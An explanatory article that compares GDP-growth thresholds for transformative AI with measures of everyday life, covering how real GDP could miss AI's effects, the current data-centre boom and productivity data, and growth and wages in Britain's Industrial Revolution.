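# Measuring transformative AI by change in everyday life rather than GDP

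## What transformative AI means and why growth became its yardstick

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large, settled civilisations. The industrial revolution brought mechanised factories and growth in living standards that has continued since. AI has not yet had an effect on that scale, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) places its transformative economic impacts in the future.

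Anyone who wants to forecast such a change, or to know whether it has begun, needs a way to measure it. Most researchers have chosen economic growth, particularly growth in real gross domestic product (GDP). Real GDP is the value of the goods and services that a country produces for the market or through government in a given period, adjusted for price changes. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. The alternative is to measure everyday life: how people spend their time, what households buy and use, which jobs people hold and how well they live.

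### A comparison with two revolutions

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to judge how much AI might matter as a philanthropic cause, and he started from the largest changes in history. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution.

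That definition is based on AI's effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than either. A system that lacked many human abilities would still qualify as transformative if, for example, it could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did.

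Because the comparison leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI becomes able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- AI becomes able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
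- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition itself.

The test about jobs and wages comes closest to something a statistician could count, but it concerns what AI can do, and an AI that could perform half the world's jobs would not change anyone's working day until employers adopted it. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

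Readers also tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The charts show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

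### Growth thresholds and doubling times

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, set a threshold for transformative AI in a draft report on when it might arrive. She reasoned that world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. She took that tenfold acceleration as the measure of the industrial revolution and defined transformative AI as software that would cause another. With the world economy growing at 2–3% a year, that would mean growth of 20–30% a year. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* quotes the passage in which world output more than doubles by year Y + 4 if developers build such software in year Y. Cotra called this a very extreme standard.

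Under her definition, the software must be capable of causing the acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. It would still count if governments banned it and growth stayed at 3%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives a shorter definition of transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. Only the shorter definition can be checked directly against published statistics.

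In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson tested whether economics gave strong reasons to rule out Cotra's scenario. He defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth of 30% a year, ten times the average since 1900, and estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause it this century.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, doubling takes 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 20% it takes 3.8 years, close to Cotra's four-year figure, and at 30% it takes 2.6 years. Growth is still close to the old pace, with the International Monetary Fund forecasting 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

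Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used doubling times for a different purpose, to distinguish a slow "takeoff" from a fast one. Takeoff is AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. As AI Impacts records his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If output grew by 12%, 16%, 20% and 30% in four successive years, it would reach 2.03 times its starting level, so the takeoff would count as slow if the first one-year doubling came afterwards. If growth instead stayed near 3% and then jumped to 100%, the takeoff would be fast. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic by present standards, since doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year.

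| Period or threshold | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 years ago (Davidson) | 0.02% | 3,000 years |
| Before 1700 (Cotra) | 0.1% | 690 years |
| After 1850 (Cotra) | 1% | 70 years |
| Forecast for 2026 (ABC News) | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Four-year doubling (Christiano) | 19% | 4 years |
| Transformative AI, lower figure (Cotra) | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Explosive growth (Davidson) | 30% | 2.6 years |
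| One-year doubling (Christiano) | 100% | 1 year |

Academic economists have since adopted the growth threshold and later changed it. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) listed annual output growth of at least 30% among the markers that others had proposed. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the later version of their research agenda sets a lower threshold, which is growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital, so it can grow at a different rate from GDP. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, expect that output could grow at up to 20–30% a year after full automation, mainly because the economy would keep adding computers and robots that do the work of people. Such an economy could come close to Davidson's threshold with a much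 smaller rise in productivity.

### Breadth and irreversibility

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found the existing definitions ambiguous and looked to the history of technology for what transformative changes have in common. The shared feature they identified was "practically irreversible change" in the course of human life and progress, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Removing electricity today would disrupt healthcare and trade and very probably cost many lives. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations behind great-power conflict just as permanently. But electricity altered almost every aspect of life, while nuclear technology altered only a few domains, a difference Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call breadth. They also consider extremity, the magnitude of a change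 relative to its period.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these elements to define three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons did. Transformative AI could do the same for most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could also cause radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. Only the radical level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI with effects on the scale of electricity would therefore be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's.

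A growth rate does not show whether a change is irreversible. A burst of 30% growth that faded after two years would pass Davidson's threshold but might leave society much as it was. AI surveillance that permanently ended political dissent would transform a country and might never appear in its growth figures. However, breadth has no agreed unit, and nobody can confirm that a change is irreversible until long afterward. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves rely on economic data. They treat a pervasive increase in productivity as a key sign of their middle level, and they plot world GDP over some four thousand years to show how far the industrial revolution stands out.

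### The case for GDP

GDP covers the whole market economy. Almost any decade has a revolution in some industry, but total output grows ten times faster only when the gains are enormous or very widespread. Davidson accepts that some fields, perhaps fundamental physics, can advance no faster than they do today, as long as the total accelerates. GDP also weights each product by its value, so analysts don't have to decide for themselves how to compare haircuts with laptops.

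GDP also has a long record. National statistical offices publish it for nearly every country, and economic historians have made rough estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Davidson warns that the early figures are highly uncertain, though they clearly show that growth was once far slower. No survey of how people spend their days goes back nearly as far.

Forecasts about GDP can be clearly judged right or wrong. In a later report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy describes the time from 5% to 30% annual growth as easily measurable. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* mentions that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a question that uses Christiano's test.

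Economic theory also gives a reason to expect faster growth from AI. Davidson imagines a world that keeps manufacturing laptops. The first billion make workers more productive, but after ten billion, another billion adds little because there are too few people to use them. AI systems that could do any work a person does with a laptop would remove that limit. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the relevant models and finds it a robust result that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Growth would be worth measuring even if it did not rise after AI replaced labour on that scale, because that would mean either the models are wrong or something is holding the economy back.

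Finally, someone who can follow only one number has a strong reason to follow GDP, because it correlates with much that people value for its own sake. People in countries with high GDP per head generally live longer, lose fewer children and get more schooling than people in poor ones. The industrial revolution changed the trends in physical health and energy use as well as in output.

The connection between growth and transformative AI is loose enough to leave room for other measures. GDP omits unpaid housework and records little of the benefit people get from free digital services. Davidson cautions that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard social welfare, including health, happiness and meaning, as the final objective, and they doubt that any single indicator will show a sharp boundary. Cotra's tenfold acceleration is the size of one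 consequence of the industrial revolution and serves as a proxy for the rest.

### Four alternatives and three uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose seven groups of indicators, ranging from computing power and energy use to interest rates and income inequality. None of them records how people spend their days. Measures of everyday life fall into four types.

A time diary records everything a person did in one day, and the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) collects these diaries for the US government every year. If household robots became common, the diaries should show adults spending fewer minutes cooking and cleaning.

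*Consumption measures* track which goods and services households use and how they divide their spending. Davidson's example of rapid change, the spread of mobile phones, fits this category. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and had 30 minutes of talk time. By 2021, around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. Davidson notes that at ten times the pace, this change would have taken four years.

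Change in occupations can be measured by how far the distribution of workers across jobs shifts between two dates. For example, the share of workers in clerical jobs might halve within ten years. Counting workers avoids a problem with counting the tasks that AI can do, which is that the list of human tasks changes with technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem in response to the investor Vinod Khosla, who has proposed a threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800.

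The *living standards* family covers health, material security and other conditions of life, and includes measures like those Muehlhauser charted. One example is life expectancy at birth. If it rose as much in ten years as it had in the previous fifty, the change would be hard to dismiss.

How well each of these measures works depends on what it is used for. A lagging indicator, which moves only after the change it is meant to show, is acceptable for recognising that a transformation is under way or has already happened. Wide coverage and a long record for comparison matter more for this purpose, so GDP and life expectancy both work well.

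A forecasting question has to be one that anyone could later settle from a published source. "Will world output grow by at least 30% in any calendar year before 2040?" meets that requirement, and so does a question about average minutes of housework in the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). Cotra's full definition is harder to use because no statistical office publishes what growth would have been if everyone had adopted the software.

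Warning is the most demanding use, and the one where GDP is weakest, because the measure has to move while there is still time to act. Open Philanthropy's takeoff report acknowledges that AI capabilities might grow explosively but affect GDP little, or only after a long delay, because of bottlenecks elsewhere. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how the effect could be delayed even without bottlenecks. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives begins at 0.1% of output and triples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, total growth looks almost ordinary for the first three years, staying below 5%. It then reaches about 8% in the fourth year and 16% in the fifth, and passes 30% in the sixth.

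Measures of everyday life can also lag, because households and employers take time to adopt what AI makes possible. Some may still change before GDP does, since an occupation or household chore can change a lot while making up only a tiny share of GDP. But they can give early warning only if smaller changes come before the radical ones, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radically transformative AI could arrive without those smaller changes. The only early evidence would then be what the AI systems themselves can do.

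## What GDP would record and what it would miss

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in many thousands of goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. A complete change in one part of life may therefore have little effect on the average. Growth can also rise because of spending that most households never notice.

### How statisticians calculate real growth

The calculation has four steps:

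1. Statisticians sort output into categories, such as haircuts or computers, and add up the money spent on each. A category's spending share is its fraction of the total.
2. They divide the growth in spending on each category by the growth in its price index, or deflator, which leaves the growth in quantity. If spending on haircuts rises by 5% and the price of a haircut by 3%, the quantity has grown by about 2%.
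3. They average these quantity growth rates, weighting each by its spending share.
4. They repeat the calculation for the next period with new shares and multiply the results together into one long series. Economists call this chain-weighting.

Growth is g = Σ sᵢgᵢ, where sᵢ is the spending share of product i and gᵢ is the growth of its quantity. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a product that makes up 20% of spending, so a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. He applies the formula to consumption, but GDP also includes investment, government services and exports, and subtracts imports.

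The choice of prices matters most when a product becomes much cheaper. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth (2021) imagines an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
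|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3-fold |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36-fold |
| Fisher index | – | – | 2.02-fold |

The last row uses Irving Fisher's "ideal" index, which is the geometric mean of the other two results, here √(3 × 1.36). The US Department of Commerce adopted this method for its official figures in 1996, according to Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000). Computer prices were falling so quickly that valuing computers at the prices of a few years earlier exaggerated growth. By 1998 a fixed-price measure put US growth at 6.6%, the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* reports.

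### A product that grows tenfold in a year

Suppose an AI service accounts for 1% of spending. In one year its quantity rises tenfold and its price falls to a tenth, so spending on it stays the same. It contributes 0.01 × ln 10, or about 2.3 percentage points, to growth. The logarithm comes from adding up many small increases over the year, each weighted by the service's share of spending at that moment.

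Official statistics measure change over longer intervals, which affects the result. The Fisher index gives a contribution of 4.9% when applied once to the whole year, but 2.5% when applied quarter by quarter. Trammell considers this dependence on periodic measurement one of GDP's fixable flaws.

An extra 2.3 percentage points would nearly double ordinary growth of 3%, so anyone following GDP would notice, but growth would still be far from explosive. To lift growth from 3% to 30%, products growing tenfold a year would need to make up about 10% of all spending.

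The contribution also shrinks if the service's share of spending falls. If the quantity keeps rising tenfold every year but the price now falls to a twentieth of its previous level, spending on the service halves each year.

| Year | Average spending share | Growth in quantity | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10-fold | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 0.5% | 10-fold | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 0.25% | 10-fold | 0.6 points |
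| 4 | 0.125% | 10-fold | 0.3 points |

After four years, people use 10,000 times as much of the service, which has added a total of about 4.3 percentage points to GDP. The total never exceeds 4.6 points, however long this continues.

Spending shares do not always fall. If a lower price leads people to buy so much more of a good that they spend more on it overall, its contribution grows. Trammell cites research by James Bessen which found that the spending shares of several important categories of goods rose as the goods became more abundant, then fell once people had nearly as much as they wanted.

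### New and better products

All of this assumes the price indices are right. A price index usually compares a product with the same product one period earlier, which works well for a loaf of bread. When a product improves, or a new one replaces it, statisticians have to judge how much of the price reflects better quality. If they miss an improvement, they record too much inflation and too little growth.

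William Nordhaus measured this error for lighting in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He priced the light itself rather than the candles, lamps and bulbs that produce it. A thousand lumen-hours of light cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional price indices for lighting rose over the same period, and Nordhaus concluded that they had overstated the change in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

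Over 192 years, that comes to an error of roughly 3.6% a year. For a product that makes up 1% of spending, an error of that size would lower measured GDP growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. If it affected half of all spending, measured growth would be 1.8 points too low. Mismeasured quality could therefore hide a substantial acceleration, but to hide growth of 30%, the error would have to be many times larger than it was for light.

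In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect AI to make such errors larger. Statistical offices adjust for quality most often in goods like cars, whose features are easy to observe and fairly stable. AI services improve quickly and in ways that are hard to observe, often without any change in price. If a subscription costs the same as last year but gives far more accurate answers, an index that isn't adjusted for quality shows no growth.

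GDP may also miss improvements in healthcare and public services. Statisticians often measure healthcare output by costs or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis may add nothing to measured output. They often value public services at the cost of providing them, so a school that taught better on the same budget would appear to produce the same amount. AI also makes it easier for companies to charge each customer a different price. If an airline set fares according to people's browsing history, there would be no single fare for a price index to track.

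Chain-weighting accounts for shifts in spending between categories, but it does not correct these errors. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the US accounts, explained in 1997 that some bias remained within the detailed consumer price indices it used to deflate about three-quarters of consumer spending.

A completely new product has no earlier price to compare with. Some of its first buyers would have paid much more, but GDP does not include this consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay. Trammell points out that the gap is largest for products that are free from the start, as software often is.

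### Free services and unpaid work

According to figures collected by Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users by May 2025, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying for that plan. The subscriptions count as household consumption, but no transaction records what the other users received.

If an architect uses a free chatbot to finish and sell more designs, GDP includes the extra sales, though the national accounts don't show that the chatbot contributed to them. GDP entirely leaves out the benefit people get from using free services for their own purposes, such as planning a holiday or learning a language.

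GDP also leaves out unpaid work such as most housework, which falls outside the production boundary that statisticians draw around the activities they count. Cooking adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home. When parents return to work and pay for childcare, GDP counts both their jobs and the childcare, although someone was looking after the children before.

AI could move work across this boundary in either direction. When a person stops paying an accountant and prepares a tax return with a free chatbot, the work moves into the home and GDP falls by the accountant's fee. GDP would include the price of a household robot when a family bought it, but not the cleaning and laundry the robot did for years afterward. It would include a hired cleaner's wages for the same work.

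### Efficiency that lowers recorded output

Most technical progress lets producers make more from the same resources. In 2017, Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura described another kind, output-saving technical change, in which consumers get the same benefit or more from fewer purchases. Coyle and Poquiz apply the idea to AI, citing examples such as a chatbot that accurately judges how urgently a patient needs care or a system that speeds up legal work.

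A couple who would have paid a lawyer $500 for a simple contract might instead get one that is just as good from an AI system they already subscribe to. They would be $500 better off, but recorded output would be $500 lower. Total output would recover if they spent the money on something else and the lawyer found other clients, but it might stay lower if the lawyer worked fewer hours. Coyle and Poquiz likewise expect total output to rise eventually but think that welfare and recorded output could diverge in the short run.

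Investment figures could go wrong in the same way. When a company produces software or creative work for its own use, statisticians often value it at what it cost to make. If a company used to spend $1 million on programmers for a system that AI can now write for $50,000, recorded investment falls by $950,000. Inflation-adjusted investment falls too, unless the price index for software drops by the same percentage as the cost.

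Even accurate output figures would show little about how people work. Coyle and Poquiz compare the present with the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs from that time would have shown more steam engines going into the economy and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. To see that, statisticians would have had to count new factories and textile workers living in towns.

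### How strange the future would look

Wentworth argues, more radically, that even if every price were correct, GDP growth would not show how strange a future economy would look to people today.

US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960, yet he guessed that a smartphone like his would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. By his reasoning, output measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds. He explains the gap by arguing that real GDP uses recent prices and so mainly tracks the products that technology has changed least. He supposes that transistors have become a trillion times cheaper, so they now have almost no weight in GDP, while housing has a lot. After a sudden jump in AI, GDP would depend mostly on whatever had not become cheap, such as old master paintings, and its growth curve would still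 look smooth.

Chain-weighting weakens this argument. Wentworth acknowledges that the sixfold figure is chained, and that rapid growth in one industry raises chained GDP for a few years until its price has fallen. In his example, the Fisher index shows output doubling in the year that brass becomes cheap. A jump in output would show up just as clearly if the products affected had a large share of spending at the time, but it could barely show up if their share was small, or if they were so cheap on arrival that they never gained a large one.

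Using old prices also creates problems. In a reply to Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Jess Riedel noted that a transistor cost around $1,000 in 1949. At that price, today's transistors would be worth vastly more than everything else the world produces, although nobody's life has improved on that scale. Wentworth agrees that old prices do not measure well-being and recommends them only for judging "how crazy we should expect the future to look". Trammell rejects even that use. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices might grow enormously even though people would still just be driving cars.

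Trammell's own argument applies whichever year's prices statisticians choose. He shows that growth as an average is guaranteed to track well-being only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way at every income. Economists call such tastes homothetic. People don't have them, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of their budget on food than a poor person does.

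He illustrates the consequences with an economy that at first produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But as food becomes abundant, they value additional food less and spend more of their money on music, so GDP growth drifts down from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. People would then have as much food as if nobody had ever invented quartets, but measured GDP would be lower.

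In a second example, output of a single good grows by 2% a year until a breakthrough automates its production and makes a second good possible. Productivity then rises by 30% a year for 14 years. After that, output of the first good doubles every year, but output of the second stops growing. By then the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before the breakthrough. The example shows that full automation and slow growth can coexist. This matters less if the aim is only to detect the change, because GDP would already have grown by about 30% a year for 14 years.

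Riedel replied that this was essentially the well-known Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which slow-growing products take up a growing share of spending and hold back average growth. He attributed the slowdown to the tastes Trammell had assumed, and saw no particular reason for automation to make such tastes matter more than past progress had. If growth stayed slow after AI could do everything, he argued, that would reveal something odd about what people want. Trammell accepted the link to Baumol, but answered that people usually expect the effect to come from work that machines cannot do, whereas in his example it arises even when they can do everything. He also thought full automation would probably change which goods people could make, as well as how fast they made them, but he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost to growth.

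In Trammell's more recent forecast, if machines automate everything, his middle range for peak growth runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. Allowing for the chance that some scarce good permanently holds GDP back, his median is ten times today's rate. That is close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, so by Trammell's forecast a GDP test would have a roughly even chance of detecting the transformation.

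The argument does weaken one reason for relying on GDP, which is that it correlates with how well people live. Trammell points out that a correlation across countries or centuries does not show which of two possible futures would be better. The future with more new goods could have slower growth. He tentatively grants, however, that GDP growth might not be a bad proxy for how fast the world will seem to be changing if people give each product attention in proportion to what they spend on it.

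### Growth without a change in daily life

GDP can also rise while households notice very little. If companies in an economy with an output of 100 spend another 10 on locally built data centres and nothing else changes, GDP grows by 10%, but nobody consumes more.

The present AI boom is a milder case. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that building and equipping data centres now costs about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have performed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP, so the economy was only about 0.3% larger as a result. The accompanying rise in share prices encouraged more spending, and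 the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

A year earlier, a simpler calculation by Furman had given a very different impression. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of that growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to US growth in 2025 once they subtracted imports.

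Imports do not reduce the construction boom's effect on gross world product, because one country's imports are another's exports. A chip made in Taiwan for a data centre in Texas counts in full. The boom therefore affects gross world product, which Cotra and Davidson use for their thresholds, more than it affects US GDP. The boom may also grow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the buildout will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

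Furman's simulation covers only spending. If AI is already helping people produce more, this should appear in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US productivity outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A month earlier, the bureau had estimated 3.6%, so a single quarter is weak evidence. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year before. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

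Most economists who have studied the recent pickup in productivity give AI little of the credit. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far and that the pickup probably came from factors older than generative AI. The paper's authors work at the Federal Reserve Board, which does not necessarily share their view. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how intensively firms use their existing staff and equipment. This measure rose by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%.

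Furman is somewhat more optimistic. He calls the signs of an AI effect in the current data "debatable and not large". In July 2026 he put AI's total contribution to productivity since 2019 at perhaps 0.5 percentage points, as Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He expected productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hoped for. He says that most companies have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, that some are less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it, and that perhaps 10% have already made large gains. Electricity also took decades to raise productivity in factories.

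The CSIS comparison and most of the Federal Reserve analysis came before the strong third quarter, so later data could lead to different conclusions. According to the bureau's release, workers received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Coyle and Poquiz recommend following this share because AI may direct more income to the owners of machines, though the share had been declining long before AI.

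### What better statistics could repair

Statisticians could correct much of this. Coyle and Poquiz suggest using performance benchmarks and customer ratings to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, and records of individual purchases to account for personalised prices. Surveys can put a value on free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. In *Review of “Making AI Count”*, Corrado (2025) adds that statistics on what different parts of a business do would help trace AI's effects across industries.

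Household accounts could bring unpaid work into the total, and Hulten and Nakamura have proposed an expanded GDP that includes it. Existing household accounts generally value unpaid work by multiplying hours by a market wage, so they would understate household output as machines took over the work. Suppose a family does ten hours of cleaning a week, valued at $20 an hour. If a robot halves the time, the recorded value falls from $200 to $100, although the home is just as clean. Coyle and Poquiz therefore call for separate measures of household productivity and of the equipment that households own.

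None of these repairs would solve the problem Trammell demonstrates with food and string quartets, because the statisticians in that case already know every price and quantity exactly. He suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy consumption, for example, could be used to measure how quickly civilisation is using up its physical resources. To measure how well off people are becoming, he favours an index he developed with the economist Chad Jones from interest rates and the value people place on staying alive.

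## Growth and daily life in Britain's Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and historians usually date it from the 1760s to the 1830s. Transformative AI is defined by comparison with this event, so Britain's experience is a test of how closely economic growth and daily life move together during such a change. Nobody at the time measured GDP or average working hours. Historians have estimated both from farm accounts, tax returns, wage records and court testimony, and they still disagree about the results.

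### How fast the economy grew

The first modern estimates made the Industrial Revolution look sudden. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated in 1962 that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Recent estimates are about 0.3%.

Early estimates of industrial growth were too high partly because of how historians averaged industries together. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial production used series that covered only 56% of industry, and he scaled up the weight of every series to reach 100%. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the rest. Suppose cotton and iron made up 20% of industry and grew by 6% a year, while everything else grew by 1%. Industry as a whole would grow by 2%, but Hoffmann's method would give 2.8%. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected this by scaling up only the other industries, and their 1992 estimates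 of slower growth became standard.

*British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) builds a yearly series of British output from the output of each sector. For farming, the team multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by the milk, meat or wool each produced. For industry, they used quantities such as tons of iron. Services were harder to measure and required assumptions, such as that domestic service grew in line with the urban population. They then weighted the sectors by their shares of the economy. Their preliminary results broadly agree with those of Crafts and Harley.

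| Period | GDP growth per year (Crafts and Harley) | GDP growth per year (Broadberry and colleagues) | Growth per head (Broadberry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 1.22% |

This growth was very slow by the thresholds proposed for AI. Even at 2.4% a year, the British economy took 29 years to double, compared with less than four years at Cotra's lower figure of 20%. Growth in the age of railways was also slower than the 3.1% now forecast for the world economy in an ordinary year. British growth increased about fourfold over more than a century. Cotra's tenfold acceleration refers to the world economy, whose growth rose as industry spread to other countries.

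Growth per head gives an even weaker signal. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) reports that output per head rose by 0.74% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. It had risen slightly faster, by 0.76%, in the half-century after the Black Death, when the population fell more sharply than output and left more land for each survivor. It also grew faster between the 1650s and 1700 than in the early nineteenth century. Growth per head would therefore rank both earlier periods above the one in which factories spread. But in the nineteenth century, output per head kept rising while the population grew by 1.3% a year. Broadberry also stresses that the economy shrank less often and less severely than before.

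Famous inventions took a long time to affect these figures. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, concludes that productivity accelerated gradually, without a "take-off". Steam power is the clearest case. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that few businesses could use them profitably. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent.

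### Engels' pause

Real wages measure how much workers could buy with their pay. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein estimated the earnings of manual workers and divided them by a cost-of-living index. He then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the extra costs of living in towns. He found that a typical working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

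Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, around the time the period ended. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen explains both phases with a single model. New technology made capital more productive, so businesses wanted more machines and buildings than the country had. The shortage raised the rate of profit from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half during the pause. Higher profits paid for more investment, which came mainly out of property owners' income. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology,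 wages began to rise with output.

Crafts disputes much of this. He recalculated the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39%, and notes that Allen's own price index gives an 18% rise in wages. With newer data, the gap between output and wage growth in the critical years from 1800 to 1830 is small. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year and real earnings by 0.15%, whereas Allen's figures were 0.63% and zero. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why so many inventions raised productivity so little.

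He also rejects the claim that labour's share of output fell, arguing that it measures wages against the wrong prices. Workers' standard of living depends on the prices of what they buy, such as food and rent, but labour's share depends on the prices of what they produce. Britain exported cotton cloth, which was rapidly becoming cheaper, so the price of British output fell relative to the cost of living. Between 1800 and 1830, wages grew by 0.15% a year measured against the cost of living but by 0.59% measured against the price of British output. On the second measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

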